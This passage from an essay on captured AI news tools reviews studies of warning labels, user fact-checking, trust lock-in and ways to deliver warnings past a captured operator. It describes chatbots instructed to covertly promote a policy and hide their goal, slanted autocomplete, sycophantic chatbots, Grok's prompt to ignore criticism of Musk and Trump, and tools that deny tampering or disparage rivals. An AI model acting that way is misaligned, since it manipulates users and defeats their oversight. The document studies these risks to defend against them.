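Some of the same researchers later tested warnings in a study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which involved 2,582 people. In the first, slanted suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. In the second, the researchers recorded opinions weeks in advance, then told some people about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift.

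Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue openly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that promoted a policy. Among those shown no notice, support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent "AI-generated" label, modelled on the notice that European law has required since August 2026, made practically no difference. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

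That result gives some support to publishing system prompts, but participants who had read the instructions moments earlier still moved half as far as everyone else. The disclosure was also honest because the researchers wrote it. A captured operator would write its own, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and auditable.

A general warning can make people harder for a chatbot to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people only that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this reduced persuasion by about 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no significant difference. The average reduction was only about two points on a 100-point scale,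 because many conversations didn't move people far even without a warning.

| Study | What the AI did | What the warning said | Change in the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, described by Dolan | Suggested slanted phrases | The suggestions are biased | None found |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Argued for a policy | This is an AI | None found |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Argued for a policy | This is an AI, and these are its instructions | Down by about half |
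| Orchinik and Rand | Argued about politics | AI can be prompted to manipulate | Down by about half |

These results suggest that people resist persuasion better when they know somebody is attempting it and can anticipate the argument. A user can dispute a chatbot's case for a housing policy, but a warning might work less well for a summary that omits the union's pay offer, because the reader has no argument to dispute. None of these experiments tested that, and all of them measured a warning's effect soon after people saw it. Users who see the same banner every day for a year may stop reading it.

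Labels can also change what people think of an AI without changing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on chatbots that flatter people who ask for advice. The more detailed labels changed how users saw the chatbot, but no label made users significantly less convinced that they were in the right. Survey answers about whether people trust a tool less after a scandal could therefore be a misleading measure of how well the warning protected them.

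### Warnings against honest tools

A captor can also issue warnings. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

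The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people who abandoned the misconception entirely fell from 34.4% without a warning to 22.1% with the stronger warning. A notice that AI systems in general may be biased had no detectable effect.

The partisan warnings about Altman contained only true statements and real photographs. Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi, and Democrats saw him with Donald Trump. A captor who can't silence an honest competitor could likewise use accurate facts to make each side distrust that competitor. Users therefore need some way to tell a well-founded warning from a smear. At a minimum, a warning should name the subject and dates affected, link to the answers concerned and be signed by groups that usually disagree. Naming the subject also lets people keep using the tool for other subjects, where its answers may still be good.

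### How often people check

In its proposed policy on AI accuracy, quoted by Steptoe, the FTC claims that consumers accept AI outputs without further fact-checking "over 90% of the time". The New Republic, in an opinion article critical of the proposal, traced the footnote to a Forbes article headlined "Anthropic: 91% of Users Do Not Fact-Check AI". The underlying research, Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), measured something narrower.

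Anthropic used AI classifiers to look for 11 kinds of behaviour in 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026. The classifiers found the user checking facts in 8.7% of conversations, and the headline figure was the remaining 91.3%. Both percentages are shares of conversations, not users. If every user checked facts in 8.7% of their conversations, independently each time, about 84% of users would check at least once in 20 conversations.

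The classifiers were also applied only to what people typed, so a user who read an answer, opened a newspaper and found a mistake would have counted as not checking unless they came back and mentioned it. The sample included people writing code and designing documents, so many conversations may have contained little to check. But Anthropic excluded very short exchanges, so the 8.7% figure is weak evidence of how often people check when they ask one question about the news and leave. The rate of checking for news answers could be higher or lower.

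Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026, reports that 51% of the 129 people interviewed described checking Claude's work against something external, such as a source document, a colleague or another AI. They had volunteered while registering for a course on using AI well, and most used AI daily, so the general public probably checks less.

The interviews also suggest why telling people to check isn't enough. Interviewees cited a lack of expertise in the subject more often than any other obstacle, including lack of time. People ask a news tool about a budget or a foreign war because they don't know much about it, so it is hard for them to notice what the answer leaves out. The Reuters Institute's survey also showed that most people don't regularly open the original articles.

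### Trust lock-in

Users who learn about a slant may still keep the tool. Forethought describes trust lock-in as a loop in which people adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others have adopted. A tool that doesn't deserve trust can still enter this loop. Somebody might build it to push an agenda, though Forethought thinks a mediocre tool that arrived early is perhaps more likely. Commercial pressure would then lead the tool to promote itself and disparage its rivals, so users who asked it for a better alternative would get poor advice.

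Capture makes this worse because a captor can buy a tool that users already trust after years of honest operation. Users have no obvious reason to reconsider that trust when the tool is sold.

Forethought expects the problem to grow as AI does more of the work of building such tools. Today, making a good misinformation tracker takes editorial judgement and knowledge of the subject, which Forethought thinks responsible groups are more likely to have. If AI can do most of the development, computing power will matter more, and anyone with money can buy that. Forethought advises people who worry about lock-in to build good tools early rather than hold back, since some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway.

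#### Do people leave?

The Grok scandals of 2025 can't settle whether users act on a warning. xAI released Grok 4 the day after it shut down the bot that had praised Hitler, so usage totals would combine the loss of any users who left in disgust with the gain of any who came to try the new model. People were still using Grok as a fact-checker in early 2026, when they made the requests that Wack and Warren studied, but those requests don't show how many others had stopped asking.

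The Hitler posts didn't deter one large customer. According to The New Republic, the Trump administration gave xAI the cheapest deal in its AI purchasing programme a couple of months later.

The experiments suggest that warnings alone won't make many people quit using AI. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in trust in AI after their warning. They consider this good news because people resisted the manipulation without rejecting AI altogether. DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning did make people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In Anthropic's interviews, 18 people described an error they had caught too late, and half said it changed how they work. They added checks rather than giving up on Claude. However, the interviewees had signed up for a course on Claude, which people who had given up on it would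 be unlikely to do.

Leaving is also harder for some users than for others. Someone who just asks a chatbot questions can easily switch to another one. It is harder to avoid AI answers built into a search engine, and a person whose assistant remembers years of conversations may lose that history by switching. Lock-in is therefore plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how strong it is.

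### Why a few checkers might be enough

As earlier sections explained, a few experts could check a news tool on behalf of millions of users, just as inspectors keep diners and air passengers safe by checking kitchens and maintenance logs. But this works only if the experts can reach those users when they find a problem.

Even a warning that most users see can leave the tool with much of its influence. Suppose a warning halves the tool's influence on everyone who sees it, as in the more successful experiments. If it reaches 40% of users, the tool keeps 80% of its total influence, and if it reaches 90%, the tool keeps 55%. Timing matters too. In the Williams-Ceci study, telling people about the bias afterwards did nothing to reverse the shift in their views. A warning that arrives the week after an election may protect people next time, but it won't undo what they already believe.

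A warning is more likely to work when it reaches someone who can act for many users at once. In February 2025, screenshots from a few people led xAI to remove an instruction telling Grok to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump. This changed the answers for all users, including those who had never heard of the instruction. A newspaper that uses a captured model to write summaries can switch models for all its readers, and a university can do the same for its students. Software can also respond automatically. For example, an app can refuse to connect to a server whose measurement is missing from the public log.

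These routes are less reliable when the owner is the one who captured the tool. xAI's staff had some reason to fix an embarrassing prompt, but an owner who bought a tool to influence an election may accept embarrassment and lost customers in exchange for that influence.

### Getting a warning past the operator

A captured operator controls the screen where users would most naturally see a warning. It can leave the notice out or bury it in a settings page. It also controls what the tool says when a suspicious user asks whether it has been tampered with. Users who get their news from the tool will read its own summary of the scandal.

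Other routes avoid that screen, but each has a weakness.

- An independent app can send the user's question to the tool through developer access and display warnings from groups the user chose in advance. The operator can cut off that access, though doing so just after a critical report would itself look suspicious.
- A browser extension can place a notice beside the answer on the operator's website. It usually can't do this inside the operator's phone app, and the operator can redesign its pages to break the extension. An extension that can read every conversation is also an attractive target for an intruder.
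- The press can reach people who have never thought about which model they use, and the operator can't block it. But careful reporting can take months, as it did with Grok's rightward shift.
- Rival services have a commercial reason to publicise a competitor's slant. Users have an equally good reason to doubt them, so a rival should point to evidence that somebody else produced.

Sending warnings by several routes would help, because the operator would have to block all of them. People also need to choose their sources of warnings before a scandal starts, so that they don't have to work out during it whether an alarming message comes from an auditor or from the captor's publicist.

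After testers publish a finding against a tool, they can ask the tool about it from ordinary accounts and compare the answers with those of other tools. If only the accused tool omits the report or describes it as discredited, the testers have a second finding that any reader can understand.

### The case for relying on people instead

The effort to make AI tools trustworthy may be going into the wrong institution. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper, argues against treating AI as a superior judge of what the public should believe. Most people can't evaluate expert knowledge, so they depend on people who specialise in passing it on. The paper prefers a system in which many of these human intermediaries challenge one another and AI is just one more participant.

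Its central argument is that the designers of an AI misinformation filter face a circular problem. To know that a claim is misinformation, they must know that their method of identifying misinformation is reliable, but to know that, they must already know that the claims it picked out are misinformation. Testing doesn't solve this, because designers can check only a tiny sample of the system's decisions. Expert consensus doesn't solve it either, because experts agree most firmly on questions that are easy or have little to do with politics. In practice, public argument reveals the filter's mistakes, and a society that leaves identifying misinformation to AI may harm the people who keep that argument going.

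The paper is mainly about AI that companies and governments use to remove or demote speech. A sceptic can extend its argument to news tools by adding the evidence above that users seldom notice a slant and that even a good warning leaves half the influence in place. Detection therefore depends on journalists, union officials and academics who know a subject well enough to see what is missing. If the public gets its news from chatbots, newspapers lose the readers who pay for those journalists. Safeguards that look better will make people switch to chatbots faster, leaving fewer independent checkers when somebody captures the tool. On this view, a donor who wants the public to be well informed should fund local reporters before funding transparency logs.

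This is a serious objection, and none of the technical proposals answers it. A log doesn't pay anyone to read it.

Defenders of the tools reply that people have already chosen to use them. The New Republic retells a New York Times story about a Californian whose ballot listed 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded it to Claude, described his values and finished in half an hour. A man in Baltimore said he spent about 20 hours researching his previous ballot and an hour on this one, using Claude's summaries. Few voters have a well-informed friend with time to discuss 61 candidates. Telling voters to rely on people instead won't help if no one is available, but making the chatbot easier to audit might.

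Human intermediaries can be captured too. In Besley and Prat's model, described in the section on plural providers, politicians buy newspapers' silence. In 2025, Meta removed a whole group of human checkers from its platforms by ending its American fact-checking programme. The decision followed years of complaints that platforms censored conservatives, and Mark Zuckerberg repeated those complaints when he announced it.

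People are harder to audit than AI in one respect, because a tester can ask a model the same question 1,000 times with one name changed but can't do that to a columnist. But a biased columnist reaches only one newspaper's readers, while a single edit to a system prompt can alter millions of conversations overnight. The two sides disagree less than it seems, since the paper accepts AI as one intermediary among many, and every safeguard in the earlier sections needs people who will argue about what the records mean. In practice, the two sides disagree about money and about how far warnings from those people would change what users believe.

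### A trial that could settle it

A field trial could answer that second question better than another survey. An operator would agree to add a harmless slant to a real product. The volunteers using it would know that some answers might change over the next three months, but not which ones. For example, whenever someone asks what to see in a certain city, the tool could describe one of two equally good museums more warmly. The operator would log the change beforehand and explain it to everyone afterwards.

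The researchers would give half the volunteers the altered tool and the other half an unaltered one. Within each half, they would randomly assign people to receive no warning, a notice inside the tool, or the same notice through a browser extension run by an outside group. They would record which museum people preferred, whether they opened the evidence, and whether they were still using the tool a month later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in continued use from 90% to 85%, they would need nearly 700 people in each of the six groups, or about 4,100 in total.

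If warned users of the altered tool favoured the promoted museum as often as unwarned ones did, the sceptics would have a strong case for spending the money on human reporters and automatic safeguards. Volunteers who expect a change are more watchful than ordinary users, so a warning that failed with them would probably fail with ordinary users too. A success would be less conclusive, because people may react differently when a warning concerns their own political party. The researchers could follow a success with a trial on news summaries, correcting each altered summary the same day.

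The warned users of the unaltered tool matter just as much, because the warning they see is false. If they checked the evidence, saw that it didn't hold up and kept using the tool as before, people can tell a real warning from a false one. If they abandoned the tool as readily as users of the slanted tool did, captors could use false warnings as effectively as auditors use real ones.
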